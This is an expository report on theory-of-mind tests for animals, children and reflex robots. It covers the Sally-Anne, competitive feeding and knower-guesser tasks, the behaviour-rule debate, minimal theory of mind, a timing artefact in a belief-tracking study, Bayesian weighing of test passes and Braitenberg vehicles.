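# Theory-of-mind tests on robots: how body shape and test layout can mislead

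## What is a theory-of-mind test, and what is a reflex robot?

A theory-of-mind test is a task whose correct answer depends on what another agent sees, knows or believes. Psychologists developed such tests for apes and young children from the late 1970s onward, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have since applied them to machines. A reflex robot is about the simplest machine one could test this way. It sets its motors by fixed rules from its current sensor readings, and it has no memory and no model of other agents.

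A reflex robot can pass a theory-of-mind test without reasoning about anyone's mind. Such a test records behaviour, usually a choice between two or more places, and the robot's shape, the position of its sensors and the arrangement of walls and screens around it can all help bring it to the place that counts as correct. An observer who sees only the result may then credit the robot with reasoning that it did not do.

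### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states, such as purposes, knowledge or beliefs, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so the individual has to infer them, and because it can use the inferences to predict what others will do. For them, a chimpanzee that imputed any mental states had a theory of mind, even if the theory was inaccurate or incomplete.

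Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze each tape for its last five seconds, handed Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room so he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box to reach bananas overhead. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the actor wanted and what he knew, but they conceded that this experiment could not settle whether she did. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of actions and picked the next step. Or she might have picked what she would have done herself, which would still require her to understand the actor's purpose, but not to think about what he knew.

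Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*, use a broader definition. They count any cognitive system, whether or not it resembles a theory, that predicts or explains another agent's behaviour by positing unobservable inner states that belong to that agent's own perspective and help cause its behaviour. This breadth is useful for studying machines because the definition doesn't require human concepts or language. A stored record inside a robot could qualify if it stood for another agent's belief and the robot used it to predict that agent's next move. In this report, theory of mind means the capacity to explain or predict what others do by attributing mental states, such as beliefs and goals, to them.

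An agent may have only some of this capacity, so it matters which mental state a test is about. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that great apes do anticipate the actions of someone with a false belief, so the conclusion about false beliefs is now disputed.

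### Four standard tests

The Sally-Anne task tests whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Wimmer and Perner devised its forerunner in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith presented the best-known version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). The experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The child passes by indicating the basket. The experimenter also asks control questions about the dolls' names and the marble's location to identify children who have lost track of the story. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children.

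The task works only if Sally's belief is false. If it were true, the child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) takes this point from Frith and Frith. Even with a false belief, a subject that picks between the two containers at random will be right half the time, so one correct answer from one subject is weak evidence of theory of mind.

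Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, object that the clearest versions of the task rely on language, and that attributing belief is more advanced than attributing seeing. Competitive feeding tests avoid both problems. Hare, Call and colleagues introduced them in 2000, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Two chimpanzees wait in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room. One is dominant, here meaning only that it gets the food when the two compete. A person places two pieces of food in the middle room, and each chimpanzee can look in under its partly raised door. In the critical trials, one piece lies in the open, while the other lies on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, out of the dominant's sight. The doors then open, and the subordinate gets a slight head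 start.

The subordinate passes if, over many trials, it goes for the hidden piece much more often than for the piece that both animals can see. It gets a head start because otherwise it could wait, watch where the dominant went and take the other piece. On some trials the experimenters also kept the dominant's door shut, so that the subordinate couldn't use the dominant's behaviour behind the door as a cue. Call (2001) describes a version with a transparent barrier, which leaves the food in the dominant's view. This separates the effect of hiding the food from the effect of having a barrier next to it.

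In that version, the answer depends on what the dominant can see at the moment of choice. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, changed the procedure so that it depended on what the dominant had seen earlier. The experimenters put one piece of fruit behind one of two cloth barriers, always on the subordinate's side and while the subordinate watched. In one condition the dominant's door stayed shut throughout, so the dominant was uninformed. In another the dominant watched the hiding, but then her door closed and the experimenters moved the fruit behind the other barrier, which left her misinformed. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched everything. In all four conditions the dominant's door was shut before release, and it normally stayed shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage. The subordinate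 therefore faced the same scene every time, and the conditions differed only in what had happened earlier.

Nine subordinates, tested in 33 pairings, got the food significantly more often when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. But they showed no consistent preference when they had to choose between two hidden pieces and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the different kind of competition rather than to a failure of social understanding.

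The knower-guesser task replaces the rival with two human helpers. In *Inferences about guessing and knowing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen, 1990), the knower hides food in one of four cups behind a screen. The chimpanzee watches but cannot tell which cup has the food. The guesser waits outside the room and comes back afterwards. Both people then point, the knower to the right cup and the guesser to a wrong one, and the chimpanzee passes by following the knower. According to the study's abstract, the chimpanzees quickly learned to do this, and they still preferred the knower when the guesser stayed in the room with his head covered while a third person hid the food.

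The word "quickly" is open to challenge. Hare and colleagues point out that the apes needed many scores of trials, with feedback after each, and that later attempts to replicate the finding failed. An animal that gets food for each correct choice can learn from the rewards which person to choose, so its first few choices in a new variation of the test are better evidence of understanding than its score at the end of training.

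Gaze following is the least demanding of the four. In the infant procedure described by Karg (2015), an experimenter sits opposite the child and looks at a target to the left or right. In the simplest version, the subject passes by looking to the same side. This response could be automatic, so researchers have added harder versions. MacLean (2012) cites experiments in which great apes followed a gaze past distracting objects and around barriers, and argues that these rule out a low-level, reflexive explanation. Krachun (2009) notes that chimpanzees also check back with the gazer when they find nothing of interest, and that they stop following someone who repeatedly gazes at nothing.

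It is less certain whether any of this amounts to taking another's perspective. Hare (2002), in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see*, considered the point unclear. A blindfold experiment that Karg recounts provides better evidence. Some infants became familiar with an opaque blindfold, and others with a trick blindfold that they could see through when it was close to their eyes. All of them then watched a blindfolded experimenter turn towards a target. Infants who knew the opaque blindfold followed her turn less. Her movement was the same for both groups, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

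### Reflex robots, embodiment and layout

A reflex robot's motor command *m* at any moment is a fixed function of its sensor readings *s* at that moment, *m* = *f*(*s*), so the robot issues the same command in any two situations that produce the same readings. An example is a toy car that always steers towards the brighter side of the room. Even wiring this simple can look purposeful.

A robot with a memory does not have that restriction. Its command is *m* = *f*(*s*, *h*), where *h* is a record it builds from earlier readings, so the robot can act differently in two situations that look alike now but had different pasts. A robot that models other agents also has a record, but part of it represents what another agent has seen or wants, and the robot uses that part to predict what the agent will do.

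Suppose each of these robots watches the Sally-Anne play and then has to drive to the container where Sally will look. When Sally returns, the reflex robot can respond only to the present scene, which consists of two closed containers and a doll. It may well drive to the basket, perhaps because the basket is brighter, but it would do the same if Anne had never touched the marble. The robot with a memory can store both places where the marble has been, but it needs some way to choose between them. The robot that models agents keeps a separate entry for where Sally last saw the marble, stops updating it when she leaves, and uses that entry to choose a container.

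On this one task, though, a robot with a memory could match that performance with the instruction "go to where the object was when the doll went out". Such an instruction is a behaviour rule, which links what anyone can observe about another agent to a response without representing that agent's mental states. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives an example for seeing: an agent will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it. A robot can pass a test by following behaviour rules, and even a reflex robot can follow them whenever it can sense the relevant facts.

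The two versions of competitive feeding differ on that condition. In the 2000 version, the barrier is in the room at the moment of choice, and a sensor can detect it. In the 2001 version, nothing in the scene at that moment distinguishes an informed rival from an uninformed one, so a controller without memory would seem unable to respond to the difference. However, a robot that turned or rolled forward during the hiding is still in its new position when the door opens, so its position can hold information about the past that its controller does not store.

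This is a case of embodiment, the contribution that a system's shape, sensors, motors and materials make to what it does. For example, a round-bottomed toy stands up again after a child knocks it over because its weight sits low and its base is curved. It has no part that detects the fall or decides to right the toy.

Layout is the arrangement of walls, screens, objects, lights and starting positions in a test. It can work like a hotel corridor where every door except the one to the breakfast room is locked. A guest looking for breakfast will find the room without knowing the building, and someone who saw only the arrival could easily overestimate the guest's sense of direction.

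Layout affects living subjects as well. In the 2001 experiment, the barriers stood 2 metres from the subordinate's door and 1 metre from the dominant's to make the competition feel real. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found that the space in which the animals competed was critical to whether subordinates showed any sensitivity to the rival's view. If spacing alone can determine whether a chimpanzee shows this skill, there is no reason to assume that it has no effect on a robot's results. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, reviewed 21 tasks from the psychological literature for use with artificial agents and warn that it is easy to design a task that looks like a test of theory of mind but can be solved using simple perceptual cues.

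### Two questions about robots and minds

A Sally-Anne task with a robot in it may address whether the robot attributes mental states to others or whether people are right to attribute mental states to the robot, depending on the robot's role. If the robot takes the place of the child being tested, its answer is evidence about whether it tracks Sally's belief. If it takes Sally's place, a person predicts what the robot will do, and the person's answer is evidence about how people understand robots. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task for the second purpose. A person's success at it would not show that the robot attributes a belief to anyone.

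Having thoughts and wants is easy to confuse with being able to think about thoughts and wants, because people attribute both to others in everyday life. *Chimpanzee minds* observes that people often attribute the second ability on the basis of certain behaviours alone. Someone who watches a robot slip behind a screen, away from a rival, may conclude in one step that the robot wants to hide and that it knows what the rival can see.

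It is also unclear what it would mean for people to be "right". Thellman and Ziemke distinguish whether robots have minds from whether it is useful to predict their behaviour by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen adds nothing to a plain description of how the device works. But Dennett argued that taking the intentional stance is, in practice, the only way to predict a chess computer's moves. Neither example settles whether the machine has a mind. People's use of such language does not settle it either, since they readily explain why Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks while knowing that he is a drawing.

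A theory-of-mind test with a robot as the subject gives evidence about whether the robot attributes mental states to others, but only indirect evidence about whether it has mental states itself. If the robot really represents Sally's belief, it has at least one representation of its own, which some philosophers would count as a mental state. But having a mental state would not show that the robot attributes any to others, since it might store a goal and pursue it without representing any other agent.

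Whether a robot is conscious, meaning whether it feels or experiences anything, is a separate question from both of these. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish beliefs and goals, which are about something, from phenomenal states such as pain. A robot could pass the Sally-Anne task by keeping an accurate record of what Sally believes, but passing would not settle whether it felt anything while doing so.

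## Why does passing such a test not settle whether a system represents minds?

Passing the test shows that a system made the choice a mind-reader (a system that attributes mental states) would have made. It does not show how the system reached that choice. A mind-reader infers beliefs from cues, such as where another agent stood and which way she faced, but a system can also reach the same choice by following a behaviour rule that links those cues directly to it.

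### The behaviour-rule argument

Povinelli and Vonk make this argument about chimpanzees in *Chimpanzee minds*. They accept that chimpanzees are good at understanding behaviour. A chimpanzee that has often seen others purse their lips and bristle can form a general category of threat display, predict that a charge will follow and act accordingly. Povinelli and Vonk call this behavioural abstraction. They doubt that the existing tests show anything more, such as that chimpanzees understand that another animal sees or knows something.

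The main example is the competitive feeding test, in which a subordinate does better if the dominant did not watch the experimenter hide the food. A mind-reading subordinate might reason that the dominant was facing the food, so he saw it, so he knows where it is, so he will go for it. But a subordinate that skips the steps about seeing and knowing can still conclude that a dominant who was facing the food will go for it.

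Let *x* stand for everything the subject can observe, past and present. A mind-reader infers a mental state *z* = *g*(*x*) and then makes a choice *y* = *k*(*z*). Its choice is therefore *y* = *k*(*g*(*x*)), which is a function of *x*. A rule that computes the same function directly, without inferring a mental state, will always make the same choice, so an experimenter who records only *x* and *y* cannot tell the two apart. The match is complete only if the rule covers every situation the mind-reader can handle, and most replies to the argument start from this condition.

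Adding controls often fails to settle the question. In a follow-up to the feeding test, one dominant animal watched the food being hidden, and a different one then competed for it. Subordinates were bolder against the newcomer, which might suggest that they knew she was ignorant of the food's location. Povinelli and Vonk answer that the subordinates could also observe that she had been absent. They predict that "control will chase control with no end in sight", because any control that changes what the rival has seen also changes something the subject can observe.

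They also reject the argument that mind-reading is the simpler explanation because it replaces a long list of learned associations with one idea. A mind-reader still needs categories of behaviour, since it has nothing else to infer mental states from. On their view, the mind-reading hypothesis therefore includes everything in the behavioural one and adds a further ability.

Penn and Povinelli make a similar case about scrub-jays, which hide food and sometimes move it later. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes an experiment in which jays hid some food in front of one competitor and some in front of another. When the first competitor was present again, the jays preferred to dig up and move the food they had hidden in front of that bird. They might have been thinking about what the competitor knew, but they would do the same if they followed a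 rule to move any food they had hidden when that competitor was around.

Some evidence suggests that animals in these experiments rely on such cues. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) discusses a 1979 study by Woodruff and Premack in which chimpanzees learned to point to the food for a cooperative trainer and to the empty container for a competitive one. The cooperative trainer always wore green and the competitive one white, so the chimpanzees could have learned where to point for each colour without intending to deceive anyone.

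Heyes also reports a later analysis of the knower-guesser experiment. The chimpanzees preferred the knower across the 30 trials in which the guesser had a bag over his head, but they chose at chance in the first five. They probably learned during the test to follow whoever had no bag.

### Does the range of evidence rule out behaviour rules?

Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, concede that a behaviour rule can almost always explain a single experiment, but they rely on the evidence as a whole. They list ten studies on goals and sixteen on perception and knowledge, with many different tasks and responses. A critic would need a separate rule for each study, usually made up after the result and without evidence that the chimpanzees ever had a chance to learn it. Fletcher and Carruthers (2013) also took the positive results as good evidence of mind-reading.

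The results of some of these studies are hard to explain by learning during the test. In one, a person sat in a booth and would take the food away if she noticed a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzee could reach through a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and it chose the opaque one more often, although it could not see her in either case. In another version, she had her head between her knees, and each tunnel contained a door. The chimpanzees had already learned elsewhere that one door was noisy and the other silent, and they preferred the silent door from the first trials.

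A chimpanzee could still have brought a general rule to the experiment, such as "avoid making noise near a competitor". Call and Tomasello argue that the critic needs more and more of these rules. How much this counts against the critic depends on whether the rules are separate, since behavioural abstraction is a general skill that could produce many of them.

Call and Tomasello think that behaviour rules cannot explain imitation. In one study, chimpanzees watched a person turn on a light with his foot. They copied this odd method more often when his hands had been free than when he had been holding a heavy bucket. An observer cannot learn which actions are worth copying from a rule that predicts what someone will do next. This is a strong reply, but it concerns goals and intentions, so it does not show that chimpanzees attribute seeing or knowing. All three imitation studies also used chimpanzees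 raised by humans.

They also argue that the critics' standard would deny young children an understanding of minds, because many of the chimpanzee studies are modeled on studies of infants. Povinelli and Vonk seem willing to accept much of this, and note that infant researchers face the same kind of problem. The comparison will therefore persuade only people who already trust the infant results.

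Whiten proposed a more precise test, which *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes as the closest thing to a standard both sides could accept. Suppose three cues each suggest that a rival knows where food is, and three responses make sense if it does. An animal that learned each connection between cue and response separately would need nine links, while one that represented "the rival knows" would need only six, three from the cues to that idea and three from the idea to the responses. The second animal should also respond correctly to a new cue in all three ways as soon as it connects the cue with knowing.

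Heyes argues that testing with a new cue would not be decisive either. She imagines a chimpanzee called Arthur, who has learned to be cautious when a rival has watched someone hide food. Arthur now sees the rival watching someone glance repeatedly at a hiding place, and he is cautious again. He may have inferred that the rival knows where the food is. But glancing may look like hiding to him, or he may associate the two because animals that hide food often glance at it. Experiments with rats have shown that animals can form such indirect associations. A new cue is useful only if the experimenter has ruled out both the resemblance and the association.

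### Simpler processes than behaviour rules

Heyes thinks the debate has relied on a poor set of alternatives. Any "if... then" sentence about behaviour can count as a rule, whether or not there is evidence that an animal follows it. One such rule for false-belief tests, from the philosopher and psychologist Josef Perner, is that someone who watched an object go into one place but did not watch it move to another will look in the first place. No experiment could exclude every rule of this kind. Meanwhile, researchers overlook submentalising, Heyes's term for well-documented processes of attention and memory that can make a subject appear to read minds.

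In a study by Samson and colleagues, for example, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room in which a human figure stood facing left or right. They were slower and less accurate when some of the dots were behind the figure, as if its different view had interfered with theirs. Santiesteban and colleagues later replaced the figure with an arrow and found an equally strong effect. An arrow cannot see, but it directs attention to one side, and the figure may have done only that.

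The same possibility arises in a careful 2011 study of ravens by Bugnyar. An experimenter buried cheese in one place while one rival was visible and in another while a second rival was visible. Later, the subject raven could choose a place while one of the rivals looked on. It tended to go first to the cheese that this rival had seen buried. The tendency disappeared in trials where a curtain with a window let the subject see the rival but blocked the rival's view of the cheese. Bugnyar concluded that ravens take account of lines of sight.

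Heyes suggests a simpler explanation based on memory. Seeing a rival may remind the raven of where the cheese went when that rival was last in view. In the curtain trials, the rival later appeared without the curtain, so the scene was a weaker reminder. She proposes a test in which the curtain and window remain but the rival has a clear view of the burial. If lines of sight matter, the ravens should choose as they did without the curtain. If memory explains the results, they should do no better than in the other curtain trials. Heyes would also replace the rivals with patterns of lifeless objects and give the task to pigeons. If pigeons passed this version, a raven's pass would be weak evidence that it represents minds.

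This is more practical than trying to exclude every conceivable rule, because each alternative leads to a prediction that can fail. It still has a limit, because a raven that passed Heyes's curtain test could be following a rule about unobstructed lines between eyes and food.

### The goggles test

The goggles test aims to rule out success that depends on rules the subject has learned by watching others. The subject first tries looking through two objects, one opaque and one transparent, which look alike from a distance except for an arbitrary mark. It then meets another agent wearing or standing behind one of them. Heyes proposed the method in 1998, building on a 1975 dissertation by Novey.

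Povinelli and Vonk describe a version of the test with two buckets. A chimpanzee finds that it can see nothing with the red bucket over its head but can see normally with the blue one. It then sees two people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that it thinks of that person as able to see. They require that the mark, here the bucket's colour, be arbitrary and that the subject has never seen how others behave with it. Ordinary buckets and blindfolds fail the second condition because a chimpanzee may have noticed that people with covered faces don't respond to begging.

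Heyes's version for ravens compares two groups. Birds in both groups learn first-hand that a screen with a red border is transparent and one with a blue border is opaque. They then compete for food with a rival who was behind one of the screens when the experimenter hid the food. In the first group, the rival is more likely to get the food after being behind the transparent screen. In the second, the rival is more likely to get it after being behind the opaque one. If the first group learns faster, the birds probably drew on their own experience, since the colours are equally easy to learn in both groups.

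The results differ between species and are still sparse. Vonk and Povinelli found no evidence of mind-reading in a pilot study, but they tested only two or three chimpanzees, with 16 to 24 trials each. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result for dogs. Infants have done better. Besides the gaze-following experiment with blindfolds, Senju and colleagues reported in 2011 that 18-month-olds used their own experience of a blindfold to predict where an actor would search. A puppet took an object away while the actor was blindfolded. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold looked to where the object had been, as if they expected her to search there, while infants who had worn a see-through trick blindfold did not.

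Kano and colleagues reported a similar result with great apes in 2019. Each ape became familiar with a new barrier that was either opaque or see-through up close. The two kinds looked the same from afar. The apes then watched a film in which an actor saw where an object was, went behind such a barrier and later returned to search. While he was behind it, the object moved and then disappeared. Eye tracking showed that only the apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked in anticipation towards where he had last seen the object. All the apes watched the same film, so its visible cues cannot explain the difference between the groups.

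Even so, a subject may be able to pass by following a behaviour rule. Perner and the philosopher Robert Lurz both object that the subject could learn whether a barrier is opaque or transparent without thinking about seeing at all, perhaps much as it classifies colours. In Kano's test, the ape could follow the rule that agents search for an object where they last "saw" it. Here "saw" would mean only that nothing opaque was between the agent's eyes and the object. The ape would learn from its own experience whether the barrier is opaque, and could then use the rule to predict where the agent will search.

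Heyes accepts that this is possible but does not think it invalidates the test. Nobody has shown that animals classify barriers in this way, and the critics have not proposed a workable experiment that would detect it. She argues that science never rules out every unsupported alternative, and that a pass would still be progress. Her reply seems fair, although a pass would not establish that the subject thinks of what the other individual is doing as seeing. It would rule out rules that the subject learned by watching others use the barrier, and show that the subject applied its own experience to someone in a different position.

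### A middle position: minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly suggest that a system could keep track of beliefs without representing them as beliefs. They compare this to how someone who knows nothing about toxins can avoid many of them by rejecting food that smells bad, because the smell and the danger usually go together. Butterfill and Apperly look for a similar stand-in for beliefs.

Their answer uses two relations. An agent *encounters* an object when it is in her field, which depends on distance, lighting, her posture and whether anything opaque is in the way. She *registers* the object at the place where she most recently encountered it. Four principles connect these relations with action:

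1. Bodily movements are directed at goals.
2. An agent cannot aim an action at an object she has not encountered.
3. Her action on an object will succeed only if she registers it in its actual place.
4. She will act as if the object were where she registers it.

These principles are enough to predict what Sally does in the Sally-Anne task. Sally last encountered the marble in the basket, so she registers it there. Anne moves the marble, but Sally's registration doesn't change, so by the fourth principle Sally will go to the basket. The principles also fit the competitive feeding results. An uninformed dominant animal has never encountered the food, while a misinformed one registers it in the wrong place. A robot's record of where Sally last saw the marble could be a registration.

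Registration is a relation to an object regardless of how the agent thinks of it, and this limit could show up in a test. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same person, but Mitch does not know this. He can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is there. But if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he registers Samantha there too. An observer that tracks only registrations could not explain why he keeps looking for Samantha elsewhere.

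Butterfill and Apperly propose an experiment with a puppet that looks like one character from the left and another from the right. An onlooker sees each side at a different time and has reason to think there are two puppets. After one "character" leaves, the onlooker reaches behind a screen for the other. A subject that understands that the onlooker has mistaken one puppet for two should not be surprised by the reach, but a subject that tracks only registrations should be, because it treats both characters as the same puppet and has seen that puppet leave.

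Whether minimal theory of mind counts as theory of mind depends partly on the definition. Registrations can be correct or incorrect, and they link many kinds of evidence to many actions, so they meet Penn and Povinelli's broad definition. They would not meet a definition that requires representing another agent's representations. Heyes finds the proposal promising, but it looks to her like a form of behaviour reading because it defines encountering and registering by observable relations between agents, objects and places.

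Butterfill and Apperly think that experiments can distinguish representing minds from following fixed rules about behaviour. In one study, scrub-jays that had stolen food before later moved their own food if a rival had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen did little of this. A fixed rule about being watched would not explain this difference. They also cite Samson's dot-counting result, arguing that another agent's view should interfere with the subject's own only if the subject represents that view. The later result with arrows considerably weakens this second piece of evidence.

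### When the procedure produces the result

In 2010, Kovács, Téglás and Endress reported that adults track other people's beliefs automatically, even when those beliefs are irrelevant to the task. Participants watched animations in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes out again, while an agent was present for only part of the time. The screen then dropped, and participants pressed a key if they saw a ball. When they expected no ball, they responded faster if the agent had last seen it go behind the screen. The agent's false belief seemed to prepare them to see the ball.

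Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, examined this result in 13 experiments. They repeated the original procedure three times, with 24 to 80 participants in each, and found the same difference every time. But when participants did expect a ball, they tended to be slower if the agent expected it too, which automatic belief tracking does not predict. This combination of opposite effects, called a crossover, appeared even when participants had to respond to the ball's absence, although the agent's beliefs should then have had the reverse effect.

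The explanation turned out to lie in a minor part of the procedure. To prove that they were paying attention, participants had to press another key when the agent left. The agent left at 10.8, 13.2 or 16.7 seconds, depending on the condition, because its time of departure determined what it believed. In the two slowest conditions, participants had the least time between this key press and their response to the ball. People are generally slower to make a second quick response soon after a first. Phillips and colleagues varied the procedure to see which factor mattered:

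| Change to the procedure | Size of crossover in milliseconds (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A wall always blocks the agent's view of the ball | 109 (49 to 169) |
| Participants have no attention check | 22 (−47 to 91) |
| The attention check comes at 19.2 seconds in every condition | 12 (−35 to 59) |
| A lightbulb replaces the agent and lights up at the original departure times | 86 (32 to 140) |
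| The agent is present, but a lightbulb sets the check at times unrelated to its beliefs | 5 (−38 to 48) |

The crossover still appeared with no agent present, as long as the attention check kept its original timing, and it disappeared with an agent present once that timing no longer depended on the agent's beliefs. In two experiments that varied the timing separately, each second of delay in the check slowed the response to the ball by about 10 to 12 milliseconds. The result was less clear when the same people did the task with and without the check. The crossover was 140 milliseconds with the check and 62 without it, although the second estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero.

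Phillips and colleagues show that a result can be easy to replicate and still have the wrong explanation, since repeating the experiment also repeated its timing problem. They do not claim that adults never track beliefs automatically, and they say their experiments leave Kovács's separate evidence from infants intact.

A simpler process inside the subject can also let it pass a test without representing minds. In 2012, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk published a simulation of food-hiding birds. Their virtual bird had a model of memory and a tendency to hide more food under stress, but no way to attribute mental states. Its stress rose when another bird was watching and when it failed to find food it had hidden. The virtual bird moved its food in patterns like those of real jays, depending on whether another bird had watched, how dominant that bird was and how close it was to the food.

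In the simulation, a few general assumptions produced several patterns, which bears on Call and Tomasello's complaint that critics need a new rule for every result. Those assumptions may not hold for real birds, though. In 2013, Thom and Clayton found no evidence that stress made scrub-jays hide more food. The simulation shows that the behaviour does not require mind-reading, but it does not show how jays produce it.

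### How much should a pass change our view?

The answer depends on how often a system without theory of mind would pass. Let *M* be the hypothesis that a system represents minds and *R* the hypothesis that it follows a behaviour rule. If these are the only possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(*M* | pass) = P(pass | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(pass | *M*) P(*M*) + P(pass | *R*) P(*R*)]

In an invented example, we start with a probability of 0.2 that the system represents minds (*M*) and 0.8 that it follows a behaviour rule (*R*). A mind-reader would pass the test 90% of the time and a behaviour rule 80% of the time. After a pass, the probability of *M* is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22. The pass barely raises the probability of *M* because a system following a behaviour rule would pass almost as often.

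Now suppose a control cuts the rule's pass rate to 10% without changing the mind-reader's. The probability of *M* after a pass becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The system performs the same in both cases, but the second pass is stronger evidence for *M* because a system using the rule would usually have failed.

The same arithmetic applies to the argument from many experiments. Ten independent passes on tests like the first would raise the probability of *M* to only about 0.45, and to less than that if a single behavioural skill explained all ten. Varied experiments make a strong case only if the alternatives would often predict failure, so experiments that all leave the same alternative open add little support.

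A control can also address one alternative explanation but miss another. Suppose we keep the prior probability of mind-reading at 0.2 but split the rest between the behaviour rule (0.7) and a timing artefact like the one Phillips and colleagues found (0.1). The control cuts the rule's pass rate to 10%, but the artefact still produces a pass 80% of the time. The probability of mind-reading after a pass is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07 + 0.08), or about 0.55 instead of 0.69.

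## How do a few reflexes and a body produce behaviour that looks intended?

A controller that looks trivial can do a surprising amount once it drives a body around a room, so people can easily underestimate how often a robot without theory of mind would pass a test. The robots described here steered by light or sound, pushed blocks, followed walls or looked for a corner. None of them took a theory-of-mind test, since none of their tasks depended on what another agent saw, knew or believed. They are relevant to such tests because their behaviour seemed to have a purpose that their controllers did not contain.

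### Two sensors and two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some of the simplest machines that behave this way in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. He meant them as thought experiments, though people have since built and simulated many of them. One has a wheel on each side, a motor for each wheel and two light sensors at the front. Each sensor is wired to a different motor, and more light on the sensor makes that motor turn faster.

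Suppose each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. Let *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> be the left and right sensor readings, *v*<sub>0</sub> the wheel speed in the dark and *k* the amount of speed that each unit of light adds. The wheel speeds are then:

*v*<sub>L</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub> + *k* *s*<sub>L</sub>

*v*<sub>R</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub> + *k* *s*<sub>R</sub>

A two-wheeled vehicle turns towards its slower wheel. Its turning rate *ω* is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance *d* between the wheels. If we count a left turn as positive:

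*ω* = (*v*<sub>R</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>) / *d* = *k*(*s*<sub>R</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>) / *d*

The speed in the dark cancels out, so only the difference in light steers the vehicle. A lamp on the left makes *s*<sub>L</sub> larger than *s*<sub>R</sub>, which makes *ω* negative, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, so that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the sign changes:

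*ω* = *k*(*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>) / *d*

Now the same lamp makes the vehicle turn left, towards it.

For example, a vehicle might have wheels 10 cm apart, each running at 10 cm per second in the dark and 10 cm per second faster for each unit of light detected by the sensor wired to it. A lamp on the left gives a reading of 0.8 on the left sensor and 0.6 on the right. With uncrossed wires, the left wheel runs at 18 cm per second and the right at 16, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. With crossed wires, it turns left, towards the lamp, at the same rate. Its forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, which is 17 cm per second in both cases, and the vehicle speeds up as the light gets stronger.

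Braitenberg titled his chapter on these two vehicles "Fear and Aggression". Smart (2020) recounts in *Planet Braitenberg* that Braitenberg expected people to see the uncrossed vehicle as a coward that keeps trying to avoid bright places, and the crossed one as aggressive, because it turns towards a light and keeps going until it hits it. Their changes in speed probably add a lot to the impression. The "coward" hurries when it is close to the lamp and slows down as it gets away, as if it were calming down, while the "aggressor" is moving fastest when it crashes.

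The equations also predict some behaviour that does not suit these labels. If the lamp is exactly straight ahead, both sensors read the same, *ω* is zero and the coward drives straight into it. What separates the two vehicles is how they respond to a small error. Let *θ* be a small angle by which the lamp lies to the left of the vehicle's heading, and suppose that the difference in readings is proportional to it, *s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub> = *cθ*. Leaving aside the change in angle that comes from driving forward, the crossed vehicle reduces the error and the uncrossed one increases it:

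crossed: d*θ*/d*t* = −(*kc*/*d*)*θ*

uncrossed: d*θ*/d*t* = +(*kc*/*d*)*θ*

On a real floor there is always some small error, so the coward nearly always swerves.

If we taped over the crossed vehicle's left sensor, *s*<sub>L</sub> would be zero and *ω* could never be positive. The vehicle would turn right whenever it sensed any light, even with the lamp on its left. Someone who took "aggressive" literally would not predict this, because they would expect the vehicle to keep hunting for the lamp.

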